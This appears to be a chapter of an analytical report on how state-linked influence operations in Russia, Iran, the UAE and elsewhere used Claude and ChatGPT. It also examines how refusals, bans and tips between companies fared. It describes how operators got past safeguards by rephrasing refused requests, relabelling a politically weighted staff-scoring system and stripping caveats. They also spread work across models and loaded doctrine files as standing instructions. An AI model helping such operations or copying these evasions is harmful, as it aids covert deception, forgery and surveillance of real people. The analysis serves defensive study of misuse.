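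## A Central African radio station and Russian state media newsrooms

OpenAI could not establish whether Politology ran "Dark Clark", but in its September 2026 report, Anthropic described a different operation as directed by the Russian state and linked it to Politology. The operator used Claude to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. In a second case, four users had Claude translate and edit for the Russian state outlets Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT. Both operations already had outlets with an audience, and much of what they asked Claude to do was ordinary newsroom work.

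### What the operator in Bangui obtained

The Wagner Group created Radio Lengo Songo in 2017 and funded it, according to INPACT/AEOW's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), an investigation by INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner. The operator, a Russian speaker, gave Claude topics and talking points. Most of the material that Anthropic sampled favoured Wagner and the Central African government and attacked France and the opposition. The operator used Claude for much more than news:

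- briefings, radio scripts, graphics and social media posts
- statements for spokespeople at the Russian House, a Russian cultural centre in Bangui
- job descriptions, and contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia
- a scoring system for journalists' articles, a three-strike dismissal process and advice on whom to fire
- forged communications from the gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence

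The operator also kept updating data on opposition politicians, which Anthropic describes as surveillance. Anthropic doesn't specify how much of that work Claude did, or what Claude contributed to the forgeries, which the operator built from original design files.

Before language models, the Russians in Bangui paid a local journalist, Ephrem Yalike, for similar desk work. He began each morning by summarizing what people were saying about the Russians and the government, then wrote articles denying the criticism. Newspapers ran the articles without naming the sponsor, and each journalist who placed one received about €15, according to Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*. allAfrica reports that Yalike earned €760 a month in a profession where few made more than €225.

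The operator's Claude subscription cost a little over €20 a month. The model could replace Yalike's morning roundup but not his contacts at the newspapers. It saved a lot of money on writing, which was only a small part of the expense. According to leaked documents cited by INPACT/AEOW, Politology budgeted $1,525,105 for influence work in the country from January to October 2024, or about $150,000 a month.

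INPACT/AEOW identified the operator as Artur Tevosyan, a translator who works in French and Russian and studied in France. He did not need Claude to overcome a language barrier, unlike the Iranian operators of "Bogus Bylines", who probably did. Claude probably saved him time and let him handle both the station's output and its personnel files alone.

### The refusal to name militants

The operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator switched to anonymous sourcing. Anthropic calls the request the operation's most aggressive.

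Such an accusation could be dangerous. In 2024, three armed, masked Wagner men seized Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for the American organisation FHI 360, in the town of Zemio. Three days later, Radio Lengo Songo published his photograph under a headline announcing the arrest of an American spy. Figueira told INPACT/AEOW that he was beaten and received death threats in detention. In October 2025, a court sentenced him to ten years, and he was released on humanitarian grounds the following April.

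The station's report didn't cause the seizure, because it came afterward. But Politology then built a campaign around the case, with a round table, a motorcycle rally and dozens of commissioned articles. An accusation on this station could be one part of an effort that also involved armed men and a court. A model has good reason to refuse if doing so has even a small chance of preventing another such case.

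How much this refusal prevented is harder to judge, because Anthropic doesn't explain what the anonymous version contained. If the operator dropped the names of the supposed militants, the text no longer gave security forces a target. If the names stayed and only the accuser became anonymous, the danger was much the same, and the people accused had nobody to confront. Anthropic also doesn't report whether Claude wrote the anonymous version or whether the station broadcast it. The operator could also have added names to a finished script by hand.

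The refusal also did not remove the data on opposition politicians. Anthropic mentions no refusal to work on that data, although an up-to-date file on a politician may be more useful to a security service than a radio item.

### The relabelled staff scores

Claude also resisted, more mildly, by flagging the political weighting in the system for scoring staff. The operator relabelled the weighting in neutral terms and kept it, so journalists at the station could still lose their jobs over the politics of their articles.

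The new labels may have made the system harder to recognise. In a fresh conversation, a request-level safeguard would have been checking something like an ordinary staff appraisal. Someone reviewing the whole account could compare the two versions and see that only the wording had changed.

In both episodes the operator came back with a milder version of the same task, as the operators of the Malaysian campaign did after several refusals. A milder request reduces harm only if it drops the part that causes the harm. Renaming a scoring criterion protects nobody, though removing a person's name from an accusation might protect that person.

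### Two invoices with a Madrid address

Anthropic first identified the operation through a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner (AEOW), and doesn't mention the refusal or the flag as a lead. The investigators had obtained two invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude. According to INPACT/AEOW's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), the billing address was a building with tourist flats in central Madrid, but the email addresses led to Tevosyan, Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. One ChatGPT invoice carried the name of a former French embassy staff member whom outlets affiliated with Politology had smeared.

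Some coverage misattributed the findings. Pro TV's *Hackerii cu legături în Rusia au folosit modelul de IA „Claude”* (2026), a Moldovan report, credited Anthropic's investigators with identifying the operator through the invoices. Anthropic presumably had the subscription's billing details all along, but it apparently did not know that the customer worked for Politology. That information came from people who had spent months studying the network.

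OpenAI linked the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts and suspended them. It told INPACT/AEOW that the users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the country and done open-source research. INPACT/AEOW argue that such simple tasks would not immediately trigger a safeguard. That seems right for press summaries, but it doesn't justify missing a forgery. A request to write a communication in a ministry's name should at least prompt a question about who authorised it, although a government press officer might make the same request.

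The attribution has several links. The invoices connect the subscriptions to Tevosyan, and leaked budgets connect Radio Lengo Songo to Politology. Other leaked documents and reporting connect Politology to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, which took control of it in late 2023. INPACT/AEOW's *Anatomy of deception* (2026) relies partly on a confidential source to identify an adviser to the SVR's director as the person who sets the network's priorities in Africa.

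Anthropic writes that the investigators' reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved, but the same investigators supplied the tip, so this is not wholly separate evidence. Still, the prompts, invoices and leaked budgets all indicate a state influence operation, and the evidence for one is much stronger here than in the "Dark Clark" case.

Politology was already worried about leaks through AI tools. INPACT/AEOW's *Breached* (2026) describes three internal Politology memos from March and May 2026, written after journalists had published an earlier set of Politology's documents. Staff had to remove names and other sensitive details from anything they gave a language model, and Politology planned to run models on its own hardware. The invoices date from the same spring, so the coordinator in Bangui was paying for commercial services while the security team was drafting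 its rules. Anthropic's ban can't have prompted the plan to run its own models, because INPACT/AEOW reported in July that Anthropic was still investigating the account.

Anthropic removed the account but reports no effect on the station, which had operated for years before it could have used Claude. The disclosure led a Central African opposition platform to ask for an investigation, according to Executive Digest's *Oposição centro-africana pede investigação sobre operação russa com uso de IA* (2026). Opposition politicians would not have learned from a refusal alone that somebody was keeping files on them.

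### How the station earned a Category Four

Anthropic put the operation in Category Four on the Breakout Scale, citing the daily broadcasts, amplification on Telegram and coverage by local news outlets.

The broadcasts on Radio Lengo Songo only weakly support that rating, because the station belonged to the same network. Anthropic rated the MEK-aligned operation a Two because it stayed within its own outlets. The coverage elsewhere is better evidence, but some of it may have been paid for. Leaked documents describe 39 articles about Figueira in African regional media, for which Politology budgeted $22,750, or about $580 each.

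The operator also arranged access to the national broadcaster, offering places on SputnikPro, a training programme for foreign journalists run by the Russian state media group Rossiya Segodnya, in exchange for airtime. Listeners would hear Russian material as part of normal national programming. This is probably the strongest argument for a Four, because the material would reach people who never chose to listen to a Wagner station. Anthropic gives no audience figures for either broadcaster.

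### Four desks for Russian state media

The second case involved four accounts whose users worked separately. Anthropic describes three of the users and gives only a published example for what was apparently the fourth.

| User | Work for Claude | Destination | Published match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova | Russian articles based on Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts | Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and RIA Novosti | One Telegram post with about 2,000 views, and similar headlines at RIA Novosti |
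| Contractor with links to Russia | Latin American Spanish articles based on Telegram posts | Sputnik en Español and the Telegram channel A Toda Potencia | No individual match described |
| Employee of a Russian state-owned outlet | Tickers, captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines | Live broadcasts, apparently for RT's English-language service | At least one item that went on air |
| Apparently a fourth user | Not described | Sputnik Africa | One exact match on X |

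The third user's source material included newswires and statements from the SVR and the Russian Defence Ministry. Claude often had to shorten a long statement to a few words for the ticker, the line of text that runs along the bottom of a news broadcast.

The matches between Claude's output and published text vary in strength. Identical wording on X is hard to explain unless the text came from Claude. The headlines at RIA Novosti differed slightly from Claude's, so an editor may have adjusted them, or someone may have summarised the same news independently. Anthropic has high confidence that the users passed their output to Russian state media, but it doesn't report that the outlets' managers told them to use Claude.

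The broadcast work is hard to classify as covert influence, because RT's viewers can see which channel they are watching. The Spanish case is more clearly deceptive, because A Toda Potencia looked independent while a presenter and producer at Sputnik Mundo supervised the contractor who wrote for it.

In the Moldovan case, the deception came from Russian and Moldovan outlets repeating the former editor's stories. A reader who compared outlets would have found what looked like independent confirmation. The editor also amplified fabricated claims about Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

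Outside researchers had seen similar chains in Moldova, with no known link to Claude. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors exploit USAID scrutiny to destabilize Moldova’s pre-election landscape* (2025) traced a story about a supposed US-funded "troll factory" to a Sputnik Moldova post that misrepresented a genuine American document. The Kremlin and its allies often published identical or nearly identical messages, some within the same minute. *Incident Alert 0088* (Tibrigan, 2025) tracked a false claim that Sandu would send 700 volunteers to Ukraine after the election. The claim appeared on obscure websites, in RIA Novosti and on Sputnik's Telegram channels.

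These examples suggest that the false confirmation depended mainly on outlets willing to repeat one another. A model couldn't supply those outlets, but it could vary the wording between them to make the common origin less obvious.

### Unverified claims presented as fact

In one case, which Anthropic attributes only to "a Russian state media operation", Claude flagged claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed. Anthropic doesn't identify the account or say how Claude responded, but it cites the case as an example of how operators made doubtful claims read as established fact.

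A request-level safeguard had more evidence to act on here than in a normal translation, because Claude had already identified the problem and the user had asked it to hide the problem from readers. Claude could have translated the claims but declined to describe them as confirmed. Such a rule would do little harm to honest newsrooms, because a reporter who had confirmed a story could say how.

The rule would have limits, because a user can invent a confirmation that the model cannot check, or delete the caveat before publication. It might be most useful for identifying accounts to investigate, since an account that repeatedly asks the model to remove warnings deserves a closer look even if each article seems minor.

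### Why translation gives so little away

Sub-editors shorten and correct other people's copy and write its headlines. At any international broadcaster, someone has to turn a ministry's statement into a ticker item or summarize a foreign opinion poll in three paragraphs. A request for a model to do this work contains a source text, a language and a length, and it looks the same whether or not the newsroom is honest.

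A political slant doesn't prove that a request comes from an influence operation either. Many legitimate newspapers favour a party, and commentators often choose facts that support their argument. The operator in Bangui told Claude to avoid formatting that would make the text look machine-written, but many writers with nothing to hide ask for the same thing.

Refusing to translate Russian government statements would stop some of this work, but it would also hinder people who oppose it. A Moldovan fact-checker needs an accurate translation of a false story to rebut it. A Ukrainian news agency may need a translation of the same Defence Ministry statement that RT's editor puts on screen.

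Information about the customer can distinguish these cases. According to Pro TV, Claude is not officially available in Russia, so a connection from there could justify a ban without judging the text. An employee's email address or a draft that later appears on Sputnik would be more specific evidence. Anthropic found the four accounts through its "internal detections" but doesn't disclose what triggered them.

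### An audience that came with the job

Among its nine influence cases, Anthropic found the widest genuine reach where state media broadcast the material on radio or television. These outlets had frequencies, channels and regular audiences before their staff began using Claude. The French advertising agency's network of about 70 sites, which had none of these, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but most of the articles Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement.

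However, an outlet's total audience does not measure how many people saw its Claude-written material. The only view count in the state media case is the roughly 2,000 views on the Telegram post. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude, and it did not rate the case on the Breakout Scale.

Anthropic writes that the users produced as much as would normally take a team of trained editors. This is plausible for people who have to write headlines, captions and scripts all day, but Anthropic didn't publish how much they produced before they used Claude. DCWeekly's archive allowed that kind of before-and-after comparison. Russian state broadcasters also employ many editors, so losing four accounts may have slowed some of their staff without stopping any broadcasts.

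## Iranian and Emirati programmes run on standing instructions

The Russian state media staff mostly gave Claude one article or caption at a time. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes two other cases in which users had Claude plan and administer whole programmes. One involved three accounts, each tied to a different Iranian propaganda institution. In the other, a single operator loaded the same file of instructions into hundreds of sessions. Anthropic links that operator with high confidence to government officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In both cases the users told Claude a good deal about who they were or what the work was for, but Anthropic reports no refusals.

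### Plans and manuals for three institutions

The Iranian users called their work "soft war" or "cognitive warfare", meaning a non-military effort to shape opinion at home and abroad. They also tied it to *jihad al-tabyin*, or "explanatory jihad", a state doctrine that makes propaganda a religious and strategic duty.

| Institution | Work that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|
| Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), part of the culture ministry | A nine-part portfolio for influence abroad, and plans for the funeral of Iran's Supreme Leader |
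| Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in the north-east | A "cognitive warfare command room" in a Mashhad seminary, which ran a content factory called "Catapult" |
| Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization | Messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and false claims credited to Western research institutes |

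Across the three accounts, Claude also helped write operating manuals, early-warning procedures, schedules for amplifying posts and systems of invented personas. The users built target databases naming international officials and Iranian opposition figures. They worked in Persian, Arabic, Urdu, Malay, Spanish and English, and planned to cover 20 languages. Some of their material attacked the Bahá'ís, a persecuted religious minority.

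The Mashhad operation started with reports that Iran's security services had already made public. Dozens of activists in several provinces repackaged them under personas with no visible link to the services, and paid campaigns then spread the results across more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. The ICCO user described a similar aim for the organisation's cultural attachés, who were "not to be the narrator, but the director".

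Anthropic rated the whole case Category Three on the Breakout Scale because IRGC-aligned channels had shared the content on the messaging platform Eitaa and elsewhere. But those channels already support the IRGC, so they look more like one community on several platforms, which would be Category Two. Anthropic published no audience figures for any of the three operations.

### Users who named their employers

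Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users connected through VPNs and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. They repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and job. OpenAI learned less about the people behind "Bogus Bylines".

The type of work probably explains much of this. Planning requests tend to expose more about an operation than requests for posts, because someone who wants a plan for a ministry has to explain which ministry it is, who will read the plan and which staff can carry it out. The same person could ask for a comment about American foreign policy without mentioning an employer.

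Users can still lie about their employers. The ICCO branding on the documents is weaker evidence of who employed the users than it seems, because they were producing the documents themselves and anyone can type an institution's name into a footer.

Anthropic had better evidence for the other two accounts. Public sources corroborated the roles of the Mashhad command room's commander and its "strategic architect". For the Bina account, public sources and technical data from the account led to a director-level official. Anthropic doesn't name these people, so outsiders can't easily repeat the check. Even so, the evidence of state influence operations is much stronger here than in cases where a company knew only that the users were probably in a certain country.

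### "Deadshot" and its doctrine file

The operator in the Emirati case ran an AI persona called "Deadshot" on a private platform, with Claude as the underlying model. A "master doctrine file" in the platform's setup gave Claude the same mission each time: "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". The Muslim Brotherhood is a Sunni Islamist movement founded in Egypt in 1928.

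The operator ran five lines of activity at once:

- a network of about 300 inauthentic influencer accounts on social media
- a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one and published human rights reports written for the state
- testimony for two named people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council
- personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists
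- dossiers on UN Special Rapporteurs, independent experts who report to the council, who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan

Sudan's army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, since April 2023. Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026) reports that UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the group, and that the UAE denies it. The operator therefore had a reason to discredit the experts and put other voices before the council.

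The instructions for the testimony required that neither speech mention the UAE, and the speeches were meant to sound like the views of independent local witnesses. The UAE also answers its critics openly in the same forum. Aletihad's *UAE refutes false accusations made before Human Rights Council* (2026) reports that an Emirati diplomat, Shahad Matar, used the country's right of reply at the previous session. Delegates could judge that statement knowing whose interests it served, but they would not have known this about the ghost-written speeches.

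The same concealment mattered to the social media network. An internal report called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset", although the operator paid for the network. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted near-identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, linking Sudan's Muslim Brotherhood to instability in the region.

Similar subject matter isn't enough to assign an account to this network. Jones's *Nobody Talks Like This* describes 50 AI-driven accounts that also concentrated on Sudan and the Muslim Brotherhood, with filler posts about sport, marketing and AI, but no public evidence connects them to "Deadshot".

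### What Anthropic could not confirm

The attribution to UAE officials rests partly on the doctrine file, which listed senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. Such a list would be weak evidence on its own, because a consultant seeking a client might address reports to officials who had never asked for them. Anthropic expressed high confidence, so it evidently had other evidence, but it doesn't describe it. It also doesn't name the officials or their departments, though it did name the Iranian institutions.

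Anthropic had a commercial reason to check its evidence before accusing Emirati officials. The Intercept (2026) reports that MGX, a state-linked investment fund from Abu Dhabi, took part in Anthropic's $65 billion funding round in May 2026. This makes an unchecked accusation unlikely, but it doesn't help outsiders judge the evidence.

In the case study, Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony or the files on individuals reached their intended audiences, but the same report's overview of trends refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". These statements are hard to reconcile, and the more cautious one is safer to rely on. Sergie (2026), in *Anthropic flags UAE-linked misuse of AI targeting the Muslim Brotherhood*, likewise wrote of testimony "to be used at the UN". Anyone who had the drafts could compare them with the council's public speeches, but Anthropic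 did not publish the drafts.

Anthropic is also unclear about which organisation the operator copied. It describes the organisation as Swiss in one passage, and in another refers to the borrowed identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. The operator may have copied two groups, but Anthropic doesn't say.

It rated the operation Category Three for being active on several social media platforms, and wrote that a higher rating would need evidence of broad public attention or an effect on policy. The rating has little to do with the testimony, which could have mattered if it had persuaded a few diplomats.

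### What the model reads in each session

A language model does not retain earlier conversations on its own. Software makes it appear to do so by saving text and sending it to the model again. A new session might begin with standing instructions, followed by notes from previous sessions, any attached files and the user's latest request. The model processes all of this text together, and engineers call it the context. On a private platform like the one that hosted "Deadshot", the operator's software assembles the context, but the developer's model must still receive it to answer.

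How suspicious a task looks therefore depends on how much of this text a check takes into account.

| Task | Who else might ask for it | What other text from the same user or operation showed |
|---|---|---|
| A speech for a UN witness | Lawyers and charities that help witnesses | The work was for UAE officials, and the speech was not to mention the UAE |
| Profiles of European lawmakers | Lobbyists preparing for meetings | The profiles served a plan to "dismantle" a movement across several regions |
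| Posts based on a security bulletin | Journalists | The posts would appear under personas with no link to the security services |
| A plan for a state funeral | Civil servants and event planners | The user worked for a propaganda institution in a country where Claude is blocked |

In the electricity campaign, ChatGPT received some requests for comments with no stated purpose. The "Deadshot" file, by contrast, gave Claude the mission each time the platform loaded it. In principle, a request-level safeguard that read the whole context could have caught the operation in any of those sessions, without connection data or account history.

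Investigators can also use a file that recurs almost word for word to link hundreds of sessions on different subjects and to search for the same passages in other accounts. This might matter in cases like the MEK-aligned operation, whose users did not share account infrastructure but worked through a shared AI agent. The agent's workspaces kept long-term memory files with approved sources, banned words and rules for avoiding detection. One user stored the movement's founding doctrine there as "strategic base data" for the others. Anthropic found the same playbook in every workspace.

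Anthropic observes that such central files let people produce material for one operation without coordinating or even knowing each other. Investigators may therefore learn more about an operation's boundaries from the file than from any single user's account. One operator in the September report was building a course to teach the workflow to others.

Hundreds of sessions would also seem to give a safeguard hundreds of chances. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check has a 1% chance of recognising the file's purpose in one session. If each session were an independent trial, the chance of recognising it at least once in 300 sessions would be

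1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. But the trials aren't independent when the text is nearly the same every time. A model that reads the doctrine as ordinary political advocacy on Monday will probably read it the same way on Tuesday. Repetition helps most when the tasks vary, since one of them may make the deception obvious.

### Why there may have been no refusals

Claude may have refused some requests without Anthropic mentioning it. But Anthropic did mention refusals in other cases, including those in Bangui and Malaysia, so the lack of any mention here is some evidence that Claude refused little or nothing of importance.

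*Anthropic Disrupts Iran's Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents* (Bezhan) covers both Iranian propaganda and surveillance. In one of the surveillance cases, Anthropic says, two units linked to Iran's security services used 16 accounts, and Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. It was less reliable when they asked for software, and the safeguards let through many requests for surveillance tools. Claude also declined to create fake personas on a large scale in a Chinese operation against Uyghurs in Syria.

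So Claude could recognise openly stated propaganda and mass-produced personas. Without the prompts we can only guess, but the requests for manuals, plans and persona systems may have passed because they looked more like administrative work than propaganda, much as the surveillance tools looked like ordinary programming.

The wording of the doctrine file may also have been less damning than it looks in a takedown report. Politicians and lobby groups openly campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, and the mission Anthropic quotes does not mention fake accounts or stolen identities. Anthropic has published too little of the file to show whether the rest described them. If it did, Claude had strong grounds to refuse. Otherwise, Claude would have had to combine the mission with a later request, such as the one for testimony that left out the UAE, to find such grounds.

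Businesses also commonly use standing instructions to set an assistant's name, tone and subject, and they expect the model to follow them without questioning them in every session. Claude may have treated the doctrine as background of this sort and judged only the task that followed. A safeguard can't simply treat long instructions or a strange persona as a warning sign, because many legitimate customers use both.

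Tests of single requests might not reveal this weakness. In April 2026, Anthropic published results from 600 election prompts, half harmful and half legitimate. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. The legitimate prompts included requests to create campaign content, where the appropriate response was to help, so a covert operator who asked for the same content would look like a legitimate user. Anthropic runs a separate test for influence operations, which is more relevant to these cases.

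The Iranian accounts offered a simpler signal. If a user mentions working in Mashhad, Anthropic has reason to have an investigator check whether the account breaks its regional rules, whatever the user wants written. Anthropic says "internal investigations" found both operations, and it doesn't mention such remarks or the doctrine file as the first lead.

Some of the Iranian output contained false attributions, which a model can question without knowing who the user is. If asked to credit a claim to a research institute such as RAND or Brookings, a model should ask where the institute published it. Anthropic doesn't specify whether Claude wrote the false attributions or the users added them later, so it isn't clear that the model failed.

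### What help with administration was worth

Anthropic writes that the Iranian plans and manuals would otherwise have needed a fully staffed programme office. That may be a fair estimate of the labour, but these institutions already had staff. The Mashhad operation could call on dozens of activists, and the ICCO had attachés abroad. *The Offline Origins of Iranian ‘Slopaganda’* (Kantz Feder, 2026) traces Iran's current methods to decades of in-person cultural diplomacy.

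IranWire's *Iran Mobilizes 40,000 Seminary Students in New ‘Cognitive War’ Against the West* (2025) describes a separate "hybrid warfare headquarters" staffed by more than 40,000 seminary students. No public evidence connects it to the Mashhad command room, but a state that can assign so many people to propaganda has plenty of writers. Claude's ability to write in many languages may have been harder to replace, especially if the users wanted to work in 20 of them.

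Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* judges that AI almost certainly sped up Iran's production of propaganda and extended its reach. That assessment covers Iran's use of AI in general. Nobody has published what the institutions behind the three Claude accounts produced before they had the model, or shown that they carried out the plans it helped write.

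The gain is easier to see in the Emirati case, where one person managed five lines of work that would normally occupy researchers, speechwriters and a social media team. Anthropic doesn't report when the operator started, but hundreds of sessions had taken place before it banned the account. The ban cut off the operator's access to Claude, but the doctrine file was part of a platform the operator controlled, so the operator presumably still has it and could give it to another model.

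## Operators who returned after a ban or used several companies' models

Anthropic's ban ended the "Deadshot" operator's access to Claude, but nobody has reported what the operator did next. More is known about "Stop News", an operation that originated in Russia. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, banned its accounts and reported its return in October 2025. This ban can therefore be tested in the same way as a refusal, by asking what the operators could no longer do.

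### "Stop News" in 2024

The operators used ChatGPT to write short comments for X and articles for websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024), some of this material attacked Ukraine and France, but much of it covered music, sport and local events. One British site appeared to carry no politics. The same users also wrote advertising copy for businesses around St Petersburg, including replies to customers' reviews.

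OpenAI thought this mix was consistent with a marketing company. It did not name the company or a client, so there is little public evidence that a government ordered the work.

Many posts came with bright, cartoonish pictures from OpenAI's image generator but drew few or no likes. Most of the X accounts had fewer than 100 followers. OpenAI nevertheless put the operation in Category Three on the Breakout Scale, mainly because several organisations, including a church in Yorkshire and a school in Wales, seemed to have announced "information partnerships" with its websites.

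The investigation began with indicators in one of Meta's threat reports. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared its own indicators with platforms and the authorities, and published four of the operation's web domains.

### The same outlets a year later

The operators were still using one of those domains, newstop.africa, in 2025. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) doesn't explain how the company found the new accounts, but their users wrote for the same sham news outlets as before and again produced Russian advertising, this time including promotions for unlicensed gambling. The operators had replaced their ChatGPT accounts but kept their websites, which a model developer can't take down.

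OpenAI doesn't say when the operators returned to ChatGPT. By January 2025, about three months after the first exposure, a TikTok channel in the network was showing an AI-generated newsreader who praised Russia, so any interruption in the network's publishing was probably short. OpenAI's models didn't appear to have generated the newsreader.

VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, found that the operators made far fewer AI images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports. Exposure may have caused the drop, but the operators were also turning to video, and they may have noticed that the images weren't attracting anyone.

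For the videos, they typically gave ChatGPT a long Russian text and asked for a script, a French translation, and a description with hashtags. In the most elaborate cases, they split the script into two-sentence pieces and had ChatGPT write a prompt for each, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI matched some of these prompts to scenes in a TikTok video about the Russian military force Africa Corps, but could not tell which service had produced the video. One caption contained a French mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation, so OpenAI inferred that the caption came from a transcript of the audio and that nobody with good French had checked it.

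This division of work left each developer with only part of the evidence. OpenAI had the script, which showed the political message, but never received the finished video. The company behind the video tool presumably received only descriptions of short scenes. A request-level safeguard on the video tool would have had even less evidence than ChatGPT had, and OpenAI does not report that ChatGPT refused any requests.

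The operation may have reached more people after the ban than before it. Its main X account for Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of the account's posts had more than four retweets, but the operation's videos did better. The newsreader's YouTube channel listed about 255,000 views across 50 videos, or roughly 5,100 each, and individual TikTok videos had between 87 and 63,300 views. OpenAI found no sign that people had shared the YouTube videos elsewhere or that the media had cited them.

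OpenAI lowered its rating to Category Two because VIGINUM and other researchers had found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add the announcements to other organisations' websites. The original rating had therefore been too high, so the lower one is not evidence that the ban worked. The operators lost their accounts and perhaps some time, but the ban did not visibly reduce their audience.

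### The articles of "Manuel Godsin"

Meta also supplied the lead for "No Bell", which OpenAI described in February 2026. A single ChatGPT account, likely in Russia, was used to write about African politics. The user mostly wrote prompts in English but sometimes pasted instructions and feedback in Russian from someone described as a manager. One article, which gave the operation its name, argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user told ChatGPT that the aim was to antagonise Donald Trump's team. OpenAI did not attribute the account to a government.

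Some of the text appeared on Facebook Pages that posed as news outlets in South Africa, Ghana, Kenya and Angola. One had about 3,000 followers, and three newer ones had almost none. OpenAI also found references to Pages aimed at Zambia and Namibia that were no longer online. The operators had apparently lost Pages before and continued with new ones.

They had more success with news websites, which published many of the articles under the name Dr Manuel Godsin. Godsin supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen, but neither the university's library nor Norway's national research database had any record of him. The author's photograph matched one on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles and rated the operation at the low end of Category Four because African news sites had published some of its work.

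Code for Africa, a network of journalists and analysts, checked the finding independently. Vanguard's *AI ‘expert’ exposed* (2026), in a Nigerian newspaper, gives the results:

| Measure | Count |
|---|---|
| Godsin articles that Code for Africa confirmed | 42 |
| Times that websites published them | 77 |
| Websites that carried them | At least 27, in eight African countries |
| Publications on sites associated with South Africa's Independent Media group | 45 of the 77 |
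| Websites that had come up in earlier investigations of foreign manipulation | 13 of the 27 |

These figures confirm that the articles reached established outlets, but not that the operators fooled 77 editors. One media group accounted for more than half of the publications, and nine of the websites were actively pro-Russian. Another outlet, The South African, had labelled its Godsin article as partner content and later promised tighter control over "paid content". If the operators paid for some placements, those placements are better evidence of their budget than of the quality of ChatGPT's writing.

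At least one article spread well beyond the site that first published it. It claimed the United States was secretly sending aid to Orania, an Afrikaner-only town in South Africa. The Sunday Independent published it on 25 September 2025 and retracted it eight days later. A YouTube network with nearly two million subscribers also ran a video on the story. MSN, Microsoft's news portal, carried at least nine Godsin articles through its partnership with Independent Media.

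The user sometimes asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini, and once had it alter a picture that seemed to come from Gemini. The altered picture became the banner of a Facebook Page about Kenya. The user still had a working ChatGPT account at the time, so this was not displacement after a ban. But the ban removed only one of at least two models the user knew how to use. OpenAI doesn't mention whether it warned Google.

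OpenAI's ban couldn't remove anything that websites had already published. Meta took down 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages. Vanguard deleted the articles it had published by Godsin after Code for Africa contacted it. The South African removed its article after the investigation came out. Those editors acted because somebody had publicly revealed that the author was invented, which an unannounced ban would not have done.

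### Fifty tweets at a time in Kenya

A tip from OpenAI about a returning operator led Anthropic to the case it labels GTG-54004. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and considered the campaign entirely domestic, though plausibly aligned with Kenya's ruling coalition. The case is therefore not a known state influence operation, but it shows how one developer can warn another.

One user had Claude produce batches of 50 tweets. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition was falling apart before the 2027 election. The user supplied the arguments and hashtags and told Claude to make the posts look like spontaneous public comment. The user also promoted retail brands with the same template, and one promotion included a link in every fifth post. Anthropic rated the campaign Category One because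 it did not spread beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

The instruction to make the tweets look spontaneous gave Claude a reason to refuse, but Anthropic mentions no refusal. Anthropic's investigators found the user because OpenAI had seen an operator return.

Public accounts don't establish whether the user moved to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT or used both from the start. If the ban prompted the user to switch, OpenAI's tip helped close off the second service as well. But Anthropic published the case months before the election, which left time to open new accounts or take the template to a third model.

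### How warnings travelled between companies

In 2024 OpenAI banned an actor behind an operation it called "A2Z", and it later linked the same actor to an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025. OpenAI said Anthropic's detailed public reporting made the connection possible, but the connection came too late to prevent the actor from using Claude.

| Case | Source of the warning | Recipient | Form |
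|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", 2024 | Meta | OpenAI | Published threat report |
| "A2Z" link, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Published threat report |
| "No Bell" | Meta | OpenAI | Lead |
| GTG-54004 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Tip |
| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | Meta | Shared findings |

Social media platforms and model developers can help each other because they hold different evidence. Meta can see which accounts run a Page, while OpenAI can see who asked its models for the text posted on it.

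The companies don't publish how many tips they send or how many lead nowhere, so these successes don't show how well the system works. Some indicators also quickly stop being useful. An operator can replace an email address in minutes, but a website with an established name is harder to give up, which may be why newstop.africa stayed in use after OpenAI published its name.

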